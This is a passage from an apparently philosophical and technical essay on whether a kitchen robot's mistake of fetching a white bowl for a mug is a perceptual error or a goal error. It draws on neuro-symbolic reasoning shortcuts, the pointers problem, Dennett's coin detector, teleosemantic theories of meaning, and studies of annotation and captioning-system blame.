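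Armstrong and Mindermann note in an appendix that reading an algorithm reveals preferences only if its variables mean what their names suggest. In *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II*, Armstrong gives an example from the game Codenames, in which one player gives a clue and a teammate tries to pick the card it refers to. Bob says "aquatic" and means the card "Dolphin". Alice's algorithm picks the closest card using a table called Bob_wordmap, which is supposed to contain the distances between words in Bob's mind. The table is bad, and gets worse with every round, so she picks "New York".

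Alice's mistake is a referent error, and her algorithm is fully visible. She could be trying to win with a terrible model of Bob, but renaming the table Negative_Bob_wordmap would make the same code look like a plan to lose. The table's name can't justify the reading that she is trying to win, but Armstrong thinks its connections to the rest of her thinking about Bob could.

### Labels that acquire the wrong meaning in training

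The labels passed between modules in real systems sometimes mean something other than their names. Neuro-symbolic systems have a neural network that extracts named concepts from an input and logical rules that turn those concepts into an answer, much like a detector and a planner. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, describe a driving system with the rule that the car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Developers train it only on whether the car should stop. A network that outputs "red light" for a pedestrian makes no mistakes in training, because either concept stops the car.

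They call this a reasoning shortcut, and point out that people tend to assume the names match the meanings because in ordinary logic programming they do. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) gives the condition as β(α(c)) = β(c), where c is an assignment of concepts, β the rules and α a relabelling of the concepts. When this holds, the relabelling leaves the answer unchanged. Marconato and colleagues review a proof that when the rules give the same answer for different concepts, even unlimited data about answers does not identify the intended network.

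The ambiguity grows when the system also learns its rules. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, treat such a system as a pair of functions, like d and U. If the first function shuffles the concepts and the second undoes the shuffle, the pair is equivalent to the original, and they count it as having the intended meaning. Many other pairs fit the training data without being equivalent to it. For the task of deciding whether two digits from 0 to 4 have an odd sum, there are 64 unintended solutions when the rules are fixed and about 100,000 when the system learns them too.

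In experiments with images of handwritten digits, one model that learned both parts scored 0.99 out of 1 on whether the sum was odd but only 0.07 on what the digits were, so its internal "digits" did not match those in the images. When the task was to give the sum itself, for which no such shortcuts exist, the same model scored 0.91 on the sum and 0.92 on the digits. The ambiguity therefore depends on the task, and a split into modules does not always produce it.

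The kitchen detector also differs from these networks in an important way, because its makers trained it directly on photographs that people had labelled. Bortolotti and colleagues tested what direct training of this kind achieves. They left out of the training data every pair with an even digit followed by an odd one, and then tested a model on the missing pairs:

| Direct training | Score on the missing pairs |
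|---|---|
| None | 0.01 |
| Correct digits | 0.40 |
| Correct digits, and correct answers for given digits | 0.97 |

This supports the modular view. When developers train each part against its own standard, the whole system behaves much more as they intended, even in situations training did not cover.

Direct training has a limit, though. Marconato and colleagues describe how a sufficiently flexible network can fit every annotation it receives and still go wrong on combinations of concepts that nobody annotated. Similarly, if no photograph in the kitchen detector's training set contained a white bowl, the annotations would fit "mug" and "mug or white bowl" equally well.

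### The pointers problem

Armstrong and Mindermann define rewards over states of the world, so an observer can write down each candidate goal. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that even writing down the goal is harder than it looks, because human values are functions of variables inside a person's model of the world.

People don't care about the light that reaches their eyes. They care about trees, cars and other people's happiness, which they infer from what they see and hear. Statisticians call such inferred quantities latent variables. In Wentworth's idealized case, an agent with latent variables Z and utility function u chooses the action a that maximizes

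E[u(Z) | a],

the utility it expects, by the lights of its own model, if it does a.

The agent wants Z to have certain values in fact, not merely to estimate that it has them, just as a person who wants a missing friend to be alive is not satisfied by a false report that he is. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that Z is defined only inside the agent's model, which may be wrong about what exists. A person may care about the happiness of ghosts, for example, even if there are no ghosts. The pointers problem is to find out which things in the world, if any, the variables in a model correspond to. Behaviour helps little, because an agent acts on its estimates, and its actions look the same whether the estimates are right or wrong.

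Wentworth writes about human values and does not discuss detectors, so what follows is an extension of the argument. The label "mug" is a variable that the detector infers from pixels, and U takes it as input. Anyone who describes the robot as wanting mugs has therefore also assumed that the label points to mugs. There are at least three candidates, and each gives a different verdict on the bowl:

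- If the label points to mugs, the detector misjudged the bowl, and the error is perceptual.
- If it points to mugs and white bowls, the detector judged correctly, and the robot pursues a wider class of things than the user intended. That is a goal error.
- If it points to nothing beyond itself, the robot pursues objects that carry the label "mug". The bowl carries it, so the robot has exactly what it pursues. This is also a goal error, but one that would extend to anything else that triggered the label, such as a photograph of a mug.

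The last possibility did not come up in the four-object table. It literally fits the planner's goal condition, "holding an object labelled mug". Whether that possibility is the right description depends partly on what the planner does when it can look again.

The extension is imperfect. Wentworth supposes that nobody can read the agent's model directly, whereas the engineer can read the robot's list. From the list, however, the engineer learns only the variable's value, not what it refers to. Wentworth also grants that many variables correspond to something in the world. The concept "tree" picks out a pattern that repeats in many places, and even an alien might recognize it because knowing about one tree helps in predicting others. Mugs are surely more like trees than like ghosts, which gives some reason to prefer "mugs" to an artificial class such as "mugs and white bowls". But the artificial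 class better fits what this detector does.

### Plugging in a perfect detector

Defenders of the modular view have a good reply, which is to keep the planner and replace its detector with a perfect one, d*, that labels the white bowl "bowl". The robot now maximizes U(d*(x)), which is 1 for the mug and 0 for the other three objects. In the four scenes with a bowl and no mug, it used to bring the bowl but now stays where it is. In the four scenes with both, it always brings the mug. A planner whose goal was to bring mugs or white bowls would still fetch bowls when given accurate information about them. Since this planner stops fetching them, defenders can conclude that its goal was to bring mugs all along.

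The reply is strong because it distinguishes two accounts that agreed in all 15 scenes. People reason about one another the same way. If a guest puts back an umbrella on hearing whose it is, the host concludes that the guest mistook it for another one, not that the guest wanted to steal it.

Critics answer that the engineer has changed the robot. Before the swap it maximized V(x) = U(d(x)), and afterwards it maximizes V*(x) = U(d*(x)), which is a different function with a different best object. The second robot's behaviour therefore shows only what the second robot pursues. As stated, this argument is too strong, because it would also rule out learning about any machine by replacing a part and watching what happens, which people do all the time.

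A better version of the argument is about what counts as a "perfect" detector. Many detectors return a number for each class, and a separate table translates the numbers into words. Suppose this robot's detector returns 3 for mugs, and its planner's goal condition is "holding an object of class 3". If an engineer replaces the detector with a flawless one from another manufacturer that returns 3 for plates, the robot will start to fetch plates, but nobody would conclude that the planner's goal had always been to fetch plates.

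The new detector was indeed the wrong one for this planner, but the engineer can know that only by already knowing what 3 means to this planner. The same problem arises when the labels are words. If "mug" on this robot's interface means "mug or white bowl", the original detector was already perfect, and d* uses a different vocabulary. If d* uses "mug" in the planner's sense, the swap shows that the planner's goal is mugs, but whether d* does so is the point in dispute.

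An engineer can also do the reverse, keeping the detector and changing the task. Marconato and colleagues take the driving system that confuses pedestrians with red lights and give it the rules for an ambulance, which may cross a red light in an emergency. The confusion, which was harmless under the old rules, now leads the system to drive on when there are pedestrians in the road.

If the engineer left the faulty detector in place and told the kitchen robot to put all mugs on the top rack of the dishwasher, it would put the white bowl there too. If told to count the mugs, it would count the bowl. One faulty detector explains all these errors, while attributing them to separate goals requires a new and peculiar goal for every task. This supports the perceptual account and weakens the idea that the robot simply has a goal of bringing white bowls. It does not weaken the reinterpretation of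 the label, which also explains the errors across all the tasks.

### The planner's goal or the robot's goal

Both sides now agree on every physical fact about the kitchen. They agree on the list, the code, the robot's choices with the old detector and its choices with the new one. What they still dispute is what the label "mug" means, and whether the thing that has a goal is the planner or the whole robot. The verdict on the bowl depends on both answers:

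| | "Mug" means mugs | "Mug" means mugs or white bowls |
|---|---|---|
| The planner has the goal | Perceptual error | Goal error |
| The whole robot has the goal V | Goal error | Goal error |

Someone who assigns the goal to the whole robot, and infers it from V, will classify the mistake as a goal error even if everyone accepts that "mug" means mugs. Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization tends to support this classification when applied to the complete system, because its only criteria are whether the system is capable and what goal its behaviour is consistent with.

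If goals are assigned to the whole agent in this way, a cook who always mistakes one brand of salt for sugar would want salt in the coffee. Every systematic perceptual error would count as an odd desire, leaving only random slips as perceptual errors. Few people would accept that about the cook, who spits the coffee out. A critic can reply that the kitchen robot never does anything comparable, but then the type of error depends on how the robot responds to further evidence, and not on V alone.

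Assigning goals to the planner is also a problem, because engineers choose where the planner begins. Suppose they rebuild the robot so that the detector returns descriptions such as "white, hollow, 12 cm wide", and the rule for deciding whether a description fits a mug moves into the planner's goal condition. The rule still accepts the same white bowl, and the robot makes the same movements as before. But now the descriptions are accurate and the faulty step is part of the goal condition. An engineer who classifies errors by the faulty module would have to call the old error perceptual and the new one a goal error, although the only change was to move some code between modules.

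Defenders of the modular view can reasonably reply that the rule does a detector's job wherever it is stored, so engineers should judge it by the annotation standard for mugs. But they are then classifying the error by what the rule is supposed to do rather than by which module contains it.

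## What fixes the meaning of a detector's label

Calling the kitchen robot's error perceptual assumes that "mug" was the wrong label for the white bowl, which depends on what the label is supposed to mean. The interface doesn't settle its meaning, because "mug" and "mug or white bowl" fit the four-object kitchen equally well. Philosophers have long asked the same question about brain states, and their competing answers have different implications for whether the bowl was mislabeled.

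### The disjunction problem

The simplest answer, that a state means whatever causes it, leaves no room for error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of Joan, who usually believes that a cat is present because she has seen one. This time, a small fox causes the belief. Joan seems to be mistaken, but if the belief means whatever causes it, it means "a cat or a small fox is present", which is true. The philosopher Jerry Fodor named this the disjunction problem. A disjunction is a list of alternatives joined by "or", and this theory adds the cause of every apparent mistake to the list.

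The same thing happens with the kitchen detector. Suppose that "mug" simply means "an object that this detector labels 'mug'". Then the label could never be false, because any object that received it would be a mug by definition. On this account, every detector would be right about everything, even an untrained one.

Measuring how much information a state carries doesn't settle what it represents either. In *Use and usability*, a review of how several fields use the word "representation", Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) imagine that a brain area known for responding to faces responds in exactly the same way to electrical outlets that look like faces. By information alone, the area represents "a face or a face-like object" and is never wrong. An observer can call the response to an outlet a misrepresentation only by adding an assumption about the task, such as that it is to recognize other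 people.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise the problem for large neural networks. Other researchers had found that separately trained networks come to treat the same pairs of inputs as similar, and had suggested that the networks are converging on the structure of reality. Landau and Keren reply that such a match cannot determine what any internal state represents. They also cite a 2026 reanalysis that corrected for chance similarity, which is more likely in larger networks, and found that many of the matches disappeared. In the kitchen example, if an engineer found that another company's detector also labels white bowls "mug", the agreement would not show whether white bowls belong under the label.

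One way to repair the theory is to count only what triggers the label in good conditions, such as bright light and a short distance. This allows for a detector that mistakes a bowl for a mug in the dark, but not for the kitchen detector's error, because it labels the white bowl "mug" in any light. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, argues that several leading theories have trouble with errors this consistent. Mendelovici's example is colour experience, which would be wrong in the same way each time if it turned out that objects have no colours.

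### Dennett's coin detector

Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, approached the question through an American soft-drink machine with a device that accepts quarters and rejects other objects. When someone inserts a US quarter, the device normally goes into a physical state that Dennett calls Q, and the machine accepts the coin. But the device sometimes rejects a real quarter, and some slugs (worthless metal discs) also put it into Q.

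Suppose the device always accepts one kind of slug, kind K. While K slugs are rare, it's cheaper for the owners to put up with the losses, but if they became common, the owners would pay for a better device. Physically, the device responds to quarters and K slugs in the same way. Nothing inside it determines whether it is a quarter detector that K slugs can fool or a detector of both quarters and K slugs that works perfectly.

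Someone then ships the device to Panama and installs it in a drinks machine there. Panama's quarter-balboa has the same weight, thickness, diameter and metal as a US quarter, and differs only in what is stamped on it. The device goes into Q for the Panamanian coin, as it would have done in the United States. Nobody has altered any part of it, but different acceptances now count as mistakes:

| Object inserted | State of the device | In the United States | In Panama |
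|---|---|---|---|
| US quarter | Q | Correct | Mistake |
| Quarter-balboa | Q | Mistake | Correct |
| Slug of kind K | Q | Mistake | Mistake |

Dennett concludes that only the purposes of the people who design, build, own and use the device determine which acceptances are mistakes. Its origin gives us a reason to call it primarily a detector of US quarters, but that too is a fact about what its designers wanted. When the purpose is unclear and more than one interpretation has good support, he holds that no deeper fact decides between them.

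Suppose, similarly, that the kitchen robot's owner sells it to a café that serves coffee in white bowls, where "bring the mug" means "bring something to put coffee in". The detector still labels the white bowl "mug", but the label is now correct. An engineer who knew everything about the robot's hardware and software, but not who was using it or why, could not tell whether the label was an error.

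Appealing to the designers' intentions helps the modular view, since in most real cases people know what the designers wanted, often because the designers wrote it down. If the robot's makers built the detector to find mugs in the ordinary sense of the word, labelling the bowl a mug is a mistake, however consistently the detector does it. But relying on the designers' intentions means giving up the modular view's claim that inspecting the modules is enough.

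Dennett applies the same rule to people, though many philosophers disagree. He imagines a tribe that calls the explosive gas in its marshes "glug". All the gas they have come across is methane. If a visitor shows them acetylene, a different gas that also burns, and they call it "glug", Dennett doubts that there is any fact about whether they are wrong. Someone who rejects this view of human language can still accept the account of the coin machine, whose meanings plausibly come from its makers and users.

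### Producers, consumers and the frog

Brains have no designers, so philosophers who want an account of error in animals look for something to replace a designer's purpose. Teleological theories of meaning use biological function, which is roughly what evolution or learning selected a thing to do. A failing heart still has the function of pumping blood. Likewise, a brain state can have the function of signalling something and fail to do so, which is how these theories allow for error.

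The theories disagree about which function matters. A signal has a producer, which sends it, and a consumer, which acts on it. In a frog, the visual system is the producer and the system that shoots out the tongue is the consumer. The frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, which are often flies but sometimes specks of dirt.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Karen Neander holds that a sensory signal's meaning depends on the system that produces it, and that the signal means whatever that system has the function of responding to. A frog's eye cannot detect nutritional value, so evolution cannot have selected it for doing so. Evolution selected it for responding to a visible pattern, so the signal means "something small, dark and moving". On this view, a frog that snaps at dirt has seen correctly. The signal can still misrepresent, as when a frog with certain brain damage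 snaps at an experimenter's hand.

Ruth Millikan gives more weight to the consumer. She thinks the signal means whatever had to be true for the consumer to do its job in the way that led evolution to preserve it. The frog's ancestors benefited when their tongues caught food, not when they caught dirt, so on her account the signal means "frog food".

Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, also defends a consumer theory. Suppose a consumer has the job of achieving an end E, and responds to a signal R with behaviour B. Then R means whatever condition ensures that B leads to E. Papineau's main example is the vervet monkey, which has separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Monkeys that hear the eagle call look up. Looking up is useful if there is an eagle, so the call means "eagle", even if clouds and low-flying aircraft set off most of the calls.

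For the frog, the theories give these results:

| Theory | What the signal means | Snapping at a speck of dirt |
|---|---|---|
| Neander | Something small, dark and moving | No error in the signal |
| Millikan | Frog food | The signal is false |
| Papineau | A flying insect | The signal is false |

Papineau's answer differs from Millikan's. He argues that each part of an animal has its own job. The heart's job is to pump, and it has done that job even if the lungs fail to add oxygen. Likewise, the system that turns the frog's head and shoots out its tongue has the job of catching insects, whether or not the stomach works. The frog must also swallow the insect, digest it and survive to reproduce, but on Papineau's view this doesn't make the signal mean "stomach filler" or "source of nutrients", because those later steps are not that system's job.

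Each side has a serious objection to the other. Neander argues that scientists who explain how frogs see need the signal to mean the visible pattern, since the visual system processes that pattern. She also argues that consumer theories make meanings too rich. An infected fly does a frog no good, so on these theories the signal should apparently mean "food that is not infected". Millikan answers that it could mean this only if the frog's eyes were sensitive to some sign of infection. Papineau objects to Neander's assumption that unhelpful surroundings alone cannot make a healthy animal's signals wrong.

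Philosophers have not settled the case. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* describes a similar dispute over visual neurons whose activity might represent prey, a flying insect, a small target or a black dot. The paper treats a theory as defective if it allows several meanings where science and common sense expect one. Baker and colleagues note that researchers have known for decades which part of the frog's brain triggers the snap but still disagree about what its activity represents, so finding the module has not been enough to interpret its output.

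### Each theory's verdict on the bowl

In the robot, the detector is the producer and the planner is the consumer. Evolution selected neither, but several of these philosophers allow functions to come from learning, and Nicholas Shea also allows design as a source. Landau and Keren recommend this broader view for artificial systems, which would otherwise have no meaningful states.

On Neander's theory, whether the error is perceptual depends on what training selected the detector to respond to. Suppose first that the training photographs included white bowls labelled "bowl", and that the detector learned to tell mugs from bowls by their handles. Training then selected it for applying the label "mug" to things with handles. The white bowl has no handle, so the label "mug" is false and the error is perceptual.

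Now suppose that the photographs included no white bowls, and the detector learned to label any pale, hollow object with a round rim "mug". It never became sensitive to handles, so training cannot have selected it for responding to them. On the producer theory, the label therefore means "pale, hollow object with a round rim", which is true of the bowl, and the detector has made no error. The error is a goal error, because the planner seeks whatever has this label and so pursues a wider class of things than the user intended. This is a difficulty for the producer theory, since the detector's label would be correct because its training was poor.

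Another possibility is that "mug" means a pattern of pixels and not a thing on the counter, because the detector responds only to pixels. Fred Dretske, who held that a state means what it has the function of indicating, raised this problem with bacteria that use tiny internal magnets to swim down to oxygen-free mud. If a bar magnet draws them upward, their internal magnets indicate the direction of the local magnetic field correctly but the direction of the mud incorrectly. Neander's solution is that evolution favours responding to nearby causes because it is a way of responding to more distant ones, and not the other way round. Likewise, training rewards the detector for responding to pixels because that is a way of responding to objects.

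On Papineau's formula, R is the label "mug", B is fetching the object, and C depends on what one takes the planner's end E to be:

- If E is that the user receives a mug, C is that the object is a mug. The bowl is not a mug, so the label is false and the error is perceptual, whatever photographs the detector learned from.
- If E is that the user has something to drink coffee from, C is that the object can hold a hot drink. The bowl can, so the label is true. If the user nevertheless wanted a mug, the planner has the wrong end, and the error is a goal error.
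- If E is only that the goal condition "holding an object labelled mug" comes true, C is that the object has the label and the robot can lift it. The label could then never be wrong about what the object is.

A consumer theory must therefore describe the planner's goal without using the detector's labels. Evolution supplies that description for a frog, but for a robot it has to come from the people who built or use the robot, which leads back to Dennett's account.

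The objection about infected flies applies to robots too. A user who asks for a mug usually wants a clean one. If the planner's job is to satisfy the user, the label "mug" might mean "clean mug", and applying it to a dirty mug would be a perceptual error. Papineau's idea that each part has its own job offers a reply. The fetching system's job is to deliver mugs and the dishwasher's is to wash them, so the label need not mean "clean mug".

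### A detector trained on human annotations

Most of the kitchen examples have assumed a detector trained on photographs labelled by people. The theories come closest to agreeing about this kind of detector. The annotation standard records what the makers wanted the label to mean, which is the kind of purpose Dennett had in mind. If functions can come from design, the detector has the function of responding to mugs even if training failed to make it do so, just as a badly made clock has the function of telling the time. That removes the awkward result for the producer theory. If the planner's makers relied on the same standard, the consumer theory gives the label the same meaning.

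For this kind of detector, the error with the bowl is therefore perceptual, as long as the standard is clear about white bowls. Recent studies of annotation suggest that such standards are clear about most but not all objects.

Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had people re-annotate four widely used image collections. At least 11 people chose a class for each object or said they couldn't decide. Their answers produced a soft label, which gives each class a probability. In COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with 80 classes, the researchers found 16,219 objects that the original annotators had not marked, but only 254 with the wrong class, or 0.7% of the original annotations. This suggests that people usually agree about what an object is once someone has noticed it.

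Kitchen items are a partial exception. The annotators saw each object with a proposed class, and Penquitt and colleagues compared their answers with a small set collected without proposals. For COCO's kitchen items, people were more likely to choose a class if it had been proposed to them. The effect was weak or absent in KITTI, a collection of street scenes. So whether people call something a mug can depend on whether that label was suggested to them.

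For *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025), two people checked the answers to a popular test of whether models report objects that are not in an image. The test uses 500 COCO images and asks questions such as "Is there a bear in the image?" Of the questions whose official answer was "yes", 9.3% had the wrong answer and another 13.8% had no clear answer. The original annotators had apparently used different definitions. Some counted a teddy bear as a bear, or an airport vehicle as a car, and others did not.

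The percentages in the two studies are not comparable, because one counts objects and the other counts questions about whole images. But Neuhaus and Hein's distinction between wrong and unclear answers matters for classifying errors. Labelling a scooter "motorcycle" is wrong, whereas labelling a teddy bear "bear" is wrong by one annotator's standard and correct by another's. A robot that brings the teddy bear when someone asks for the bear may therefore have made no perceptual error, depending on whose definition applies.

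The choice can also change how models rank. Neuhaus and Hein tested 17 models, and the one with the best average score under the old answers fell to tenth after they corrected wrong answers and removed unclear questions. Penquitt and colleagues found that detector rankings stayed largely stable under their new annotations, so the effect varies between tests.

Even one person's standard can shift. *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026) describes camera images that people sorted into visibility classes such as "clear", "cloudy" and "obscured". The person whose labels served as the reference sorted 232 of the images in May and again in August, and changed 54% of the labels the second time. Most of the changes were small, and of the 161 images that received a visibility class both times, 94% stayed within one class of the original. Judged by exact class, a detector that matched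 the May labels would have been wrong about half the time in August, even though the detector had not changed.

The standard for labelling mugs and bowls is probably much steadier than the one for visibility, because degrees of visibility shade into one another more. Few people would call an ordinary white bowl a mug, but a tall drinking bowl without a handle would be harder to classify. If six of 11 annotators called it a mug and five called it a bowl, its soft label would be about 0.55 for "mug" and 0.45 for "bowl". A detector that labelled it "mug" with a score of 0.91 would be much more confident than people are. That is a perceptual failing, even though the detector would not have chosen the wrong class.

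### A detector trained together with the planner

Engineers can also train a detector and a planner as one system, using only a reward for completing the task. Suppose the detector sends the planner a code number from 1 to 50 for each object, and nobody decides in advance what the numbers mean. The robot gets a reward when it brings the user a mug. After training, the detector sends code 3 for mugs, and when the user asks for a mug, the planner fetches objects with code 3. In a new kitchen, the detector sends code 3 for a white bowl, and the robot brings the bowl.

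Code 3 has no annotation standard. If the mugs in the training kitchens were exactly the pale, hollow objects with round rims, producer and consumer theories classify the error differently. On Neander's producer theory, code 3 means the visible pattern that the detector became sensitive to. The bowl has that pattern, so the code is correct and the error is a goal error. On a consumer theory, code 3 means that the object is a mug, because that had to be true for fetching to earn the reward. The code is therefore wrong for the bowl, and the error is perceptual.

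Philosophers have argued over a similar case. Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called kimu, whose predators, the snorf, hunt in the valleys at dawn. A mutation makes some kimu notice red things and approach them. These kimu climb the hills each morning to see the red sunrise, so they escape the snorf and pass the mutation on. Pietroski finds it obvious that the state red things produce in them means "red", since a kimu would walk toward a red flag in a crowd of snorf, but a consumer theory seems to imply that it means "no snorf here".

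Papineau replies that the answer depends on how many uses the state has. If it only leads the kimu away from snorf, "no snorf here" is a reasonable interpretation. If the kimu also use it to find apples and avoid blood, the only condition that would make all these activities succeed is that something is red. The same reasoning suggests that code 3 would be less ambiguous if the robot used it for several tasks. If the robot has earned rewards for using the code to fetch mugs, count them and load them into a dishwasher, the condition that would make all these tasks succeed is probably that the object is a mug. If the robot has learned only to bring something for coffee, the code could equally well mean "holds coffee".

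Dennett's account is less decisive here than it was for the coin machine. The designers built the robot to bring mugs, so it has certainly made a mistake, but they had no purpose for code 3 in particular. If "mug" and "pale, hollow object with a round rim" are both well-supported interpretations of the code, Dennett would say there is no fact about which is correct. The error would then be neither definitely perceptual nor definitely a goal error.

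Some researchers hope to find the meaning of an internal state by matching a network to a simple algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) considers a task that involves judging whether two faces have the same expression. Suppose a network behaves almost exactly like an algorithm with a variable for "same expression", but the part of the network that matches this variable is in its "same" state for one pair of faces with different expressions. The paper describes it as natural to say that this part misrepresents the pair as the same, and that the misrepresentation may help explain why the network gives the wrong answer.

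For the robot, this approach would treat code 3 as a variable for "mug" in the algorithm "if the object is a mug, fetch it", and count the white bowl as an exception. But an algorithm with a variable for "mug or white bowl" would match the robot without exceptions, so preferring the imperfect match requires a view about what the code is for. Baker and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about experiments that change an internal state and observe the effect on behaviour. Such experiments can show that a system uses the state, but saying what the state represents still depends on a hypothesis about the system's goals.

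### A detector that searches for the user's own word

An open-vocabulary detector has no fixed list of classes. It takes an image and a word or phrase, and returns the objects that match. If the user says "bring the mug" and the robot passes "mug" straight to the detector, the obvious standard is what the user meant by the word. Such detectors learn from large collections of images and text, so the producer theory and the user's purpose usually both give the word its ordinary English meaning. If the detector then returns a white bowl, the error is perceptual.

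People mean different things by the same word, and the detector receives only the word. A child who asks for the bear probably wants the teddy bear, while a visitor to a wildlife park probably means the animal. Every request here raises the kind of case that Neuhaus and Hein had to mark as unclear, because each user supplies a new standard. This is like moving Dennett's coin machine between the United States and Panama several times a day. A detector that returns nothing for "bear" in the child's bedroom may be applying the most common definition correctly, but the robot will still fail to find the toy.

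Many robots reword the user's request before it reaches the detector. In Agarwal and colleagues' robot, a language model writes the detector's query. If the user asks for a mug and the language model writes "cup", the detector may return a paper cup, which matches the query but not the request. Whether this is a perceptual error depends on whether the language model counts as part of the robot's perception. It is natural to say that the robot saw correctly but looked for the wrong thing. That makes the mistake closer to a goal error, although it came from replacing a word and not from any change in what the robot was trying to do for the user.

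### When the detector and the planner use a word differently

The modular view is hardest to defend when each module is correct by its own standard. Suppose the detector was trained on a public image collection whose annotators used "cup" for teacups, mugs and paper cups. The planner's developers built it to set the table for afternoon tea, and by "cup" they meant a teacup. A mug is on the near side of the counter and a teacup is on the far side. The detector labels both "cup", the planner selects the nearer one, and the robot sets the table with the mug.

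The label on the mug is correct by the annotators' standard, and the planner selected an object labelled "cup", as it was supposed to. If the label keeps the meaning that the detector's makers gave it, the label is true and the goal condition covers more than the planner's designers intended, so the error is a goal error. If the label means what it must mean for the planner to work as intended, it is false of the mug and the error is perceptual, even though the detector labelled the mug as it was trained to. Dennett's appeal to purposes does not settle which verdict is right, because the two groups of designers had different purposes for the same word.

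Baker and colleagues describe a kind of error, which they call misuse, that fits this case better than either goal error or perceptual error. A person wearing prism glasses, which shift the visual scene, reaches to one side of an object. The person's visual system still carries good information about where the object is, but the part that controls the arm uses it wrongly. The label "cup" also carried good information, but the planner used it as if it excluded mugs.

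They add that reusing a representation for a new purpose is not always misuse. People use positions in space to represent dates on a timeline, and engineers often retrain a network built for one task to do another. A state put to a new use can acquire a new meaning. If the team that maintains the tea robot agrees that "cup" now means "teacup", the detector's label for the mug becomes a mistake, and the team has a reason to retrain it. Until then, the fault is arguably a missing specification, since nobody wrote down what "cup" meant at the interface.

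The result of the replacement test depends on the same choice of standard. If the engineer corrects the list by the annotators' standard, the mug keeps its label and the test does not attribute the error to the detector. If the engineer uses the planner's standard, the robot brings the teacup and the test attributes the error to the detector.

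## Whether replacing modules one at a time identifies a single fault

Replacing modules one at a time identifies a single fault only if exactly one correction fixes each failed run. Real systems don't always meet this condition, even when everyone who built the robot agrees on what each label means and an engineer can write down the list the detector should have produced. Two different corrections may each fix a run, or neither may fix it alone, and a correction sometimes makes the result worse.

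### A captioning system with human corrections

Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, ran the test on a program that captions photographs. The program has three learned parts. A detector chooses words from a 1,000-word vocabulary for what is in the image and gives each a confidence score. A language model composes 500 likely captions from those words without access to the image. A reranker compares the captions with the image and selects the best match.

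Paid crowd workers supplied the corrections for 1,000 photographs. They removed wrong words from the detector's list and added missing ones, struck out captions that were clumsy or made no sense, and picked the best of the reranker's top ten. Workers also rated the final captions, with 4 or 5 out of 5 counted as satisfactory.

| Output corrected | Satisfactory captions | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
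| None | 57.8% | – |
| Detector | 68.0% | 10.2 |
| Language model | 59.3% | 1.5 |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 15.8 |
| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 |

The system's designers had assumed that improving the detector would help more than improving the reranker, but the test showed that they were wrong. The method worked well as a guide to where a team should focus its effort. The three separate gains add up to 27.5 points, close to the 29.1 points from correcting everything. Someone who saw only these totals might conclude that a single faulty module caused each bad caption.

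Individual captions don't fit that conclusion. The program captioned one photograph with no blender in it "A blender sitting on top of a cake". The detector listed "blender", but with a score of only 0.57. The language model then composed an implausible sentence from the word, and the reranker selected that sentence despite the low score. Each module did something wrong even by Ng's standard, which judges a module only on the input it received. Removing "blender" from the list would probably have prevented the caption, but so might a language model with more common sense or a reranker that gave more weight to the detector's scores.

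In another case, a correction made the caption worse. The photograph showed a teddy bear with glasses and a keyboard. The detector also listed a computer, which was not there, and the caption put the bear on top of a computer. The corrected list left out the computer and gave every remaining word a score of 1.0. The new caption described a person wearing glasses and holding a teddy bear, though the picture had no person in it. Nushi and colleagues explain that the language model assigns a low probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses, so the caption included a person wearing them instead. A replacement test on this photograph would find no fault in the detector, because correcting its output did not improve the caption, even though its list was wrong.

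The overall figures show a slight sign of the same effect. When workers corrected only the objects in the detector's list, 69.1% of captions were satisfactory. Correcting the activities as well lowered the figure to 68.0%. The difference is 11 photographs in 1,000, which could be noise in the ratings. But Nushi and colleagues found captions such as "A woman holding an office", in which the language model failed to fit a corrected activity into a sensible sentence.

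Some failures came from limits that correcting a single output could not overcome. For 19.2% of the photographs, most workers found no suitable caption among the reranker's top ten, so even a perfect reranker could not have selected a good one. One photograph showed a guitar, but the system's vocabulary did not include the word "guitar".

### Why blame needs a specification

Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021), in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, use the blender and the teddy bear to explain why assigning blame is harder in systems built from learned modules. They compare the captioning program with a tax return program that also has three modules, which compute a person's income for tax purposes, compute the deductions and write the return. Each module has a specification that determines whether its output is correct for a given input.

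Suppose the deductions on a tax return are wrong, but only because the first module got the income wrong. The deductions module did what its specification requires with the number it received, so the fault is in the first module. Correcting a fault in this program should never make its results less correct overall, though it may expose a second fault that the first one was hiding.

Learned modules have no comparable specification. Developers use machine learning for captions because nobody can write down the rule for a good one, and people may disagree even about a single caption. Even when people agree, developers expect some outputs to be wrong. They might be pleased with 30% accuracy on a hard problem and find 99% merely acceptable on another. One wrong caption is therefore not a defect in the way that one wrong tax return is.

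Kästner and colleagues acknowledge that most specifications in ordinary software are informal or unwritten, although engineers can usually supply one when a dispute arises, or renegotiate it with whoever uses the module's output. Modules that each follow a clear description can also interfere with one another. In their example, one blog plug-in replaces the text "[:weather:]" and another turns ":]" into a smiling face. If the second plug-in runs first, it turns the end of the weather tag into a face and leaves a mangled tag on the page.

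The kitchen detector's correct behavior is specified less fully than the tax program's but more fully than the captioning program's. Its annotation standard determines whether most individual labels are right, while the captioning program's language model has no comparable standard. But the annotation standard doesn't set an acceptable error rate for the detector or specify how the planner should handle the remaining errors.

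### A wrong object with every module within its limits

Suppose the detector's makers supply the missing limit. They promise that the detector will label no more than 2% of other objects "mug", and testing confirms a rate of exactly 2%. The planner's makers promise that the robot will fetch the nearest object labelled "mug", and it always does. The robot then goes to work in a kitchen with one mug, which the detector always labels correctly, and 50 other objects. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false mug is

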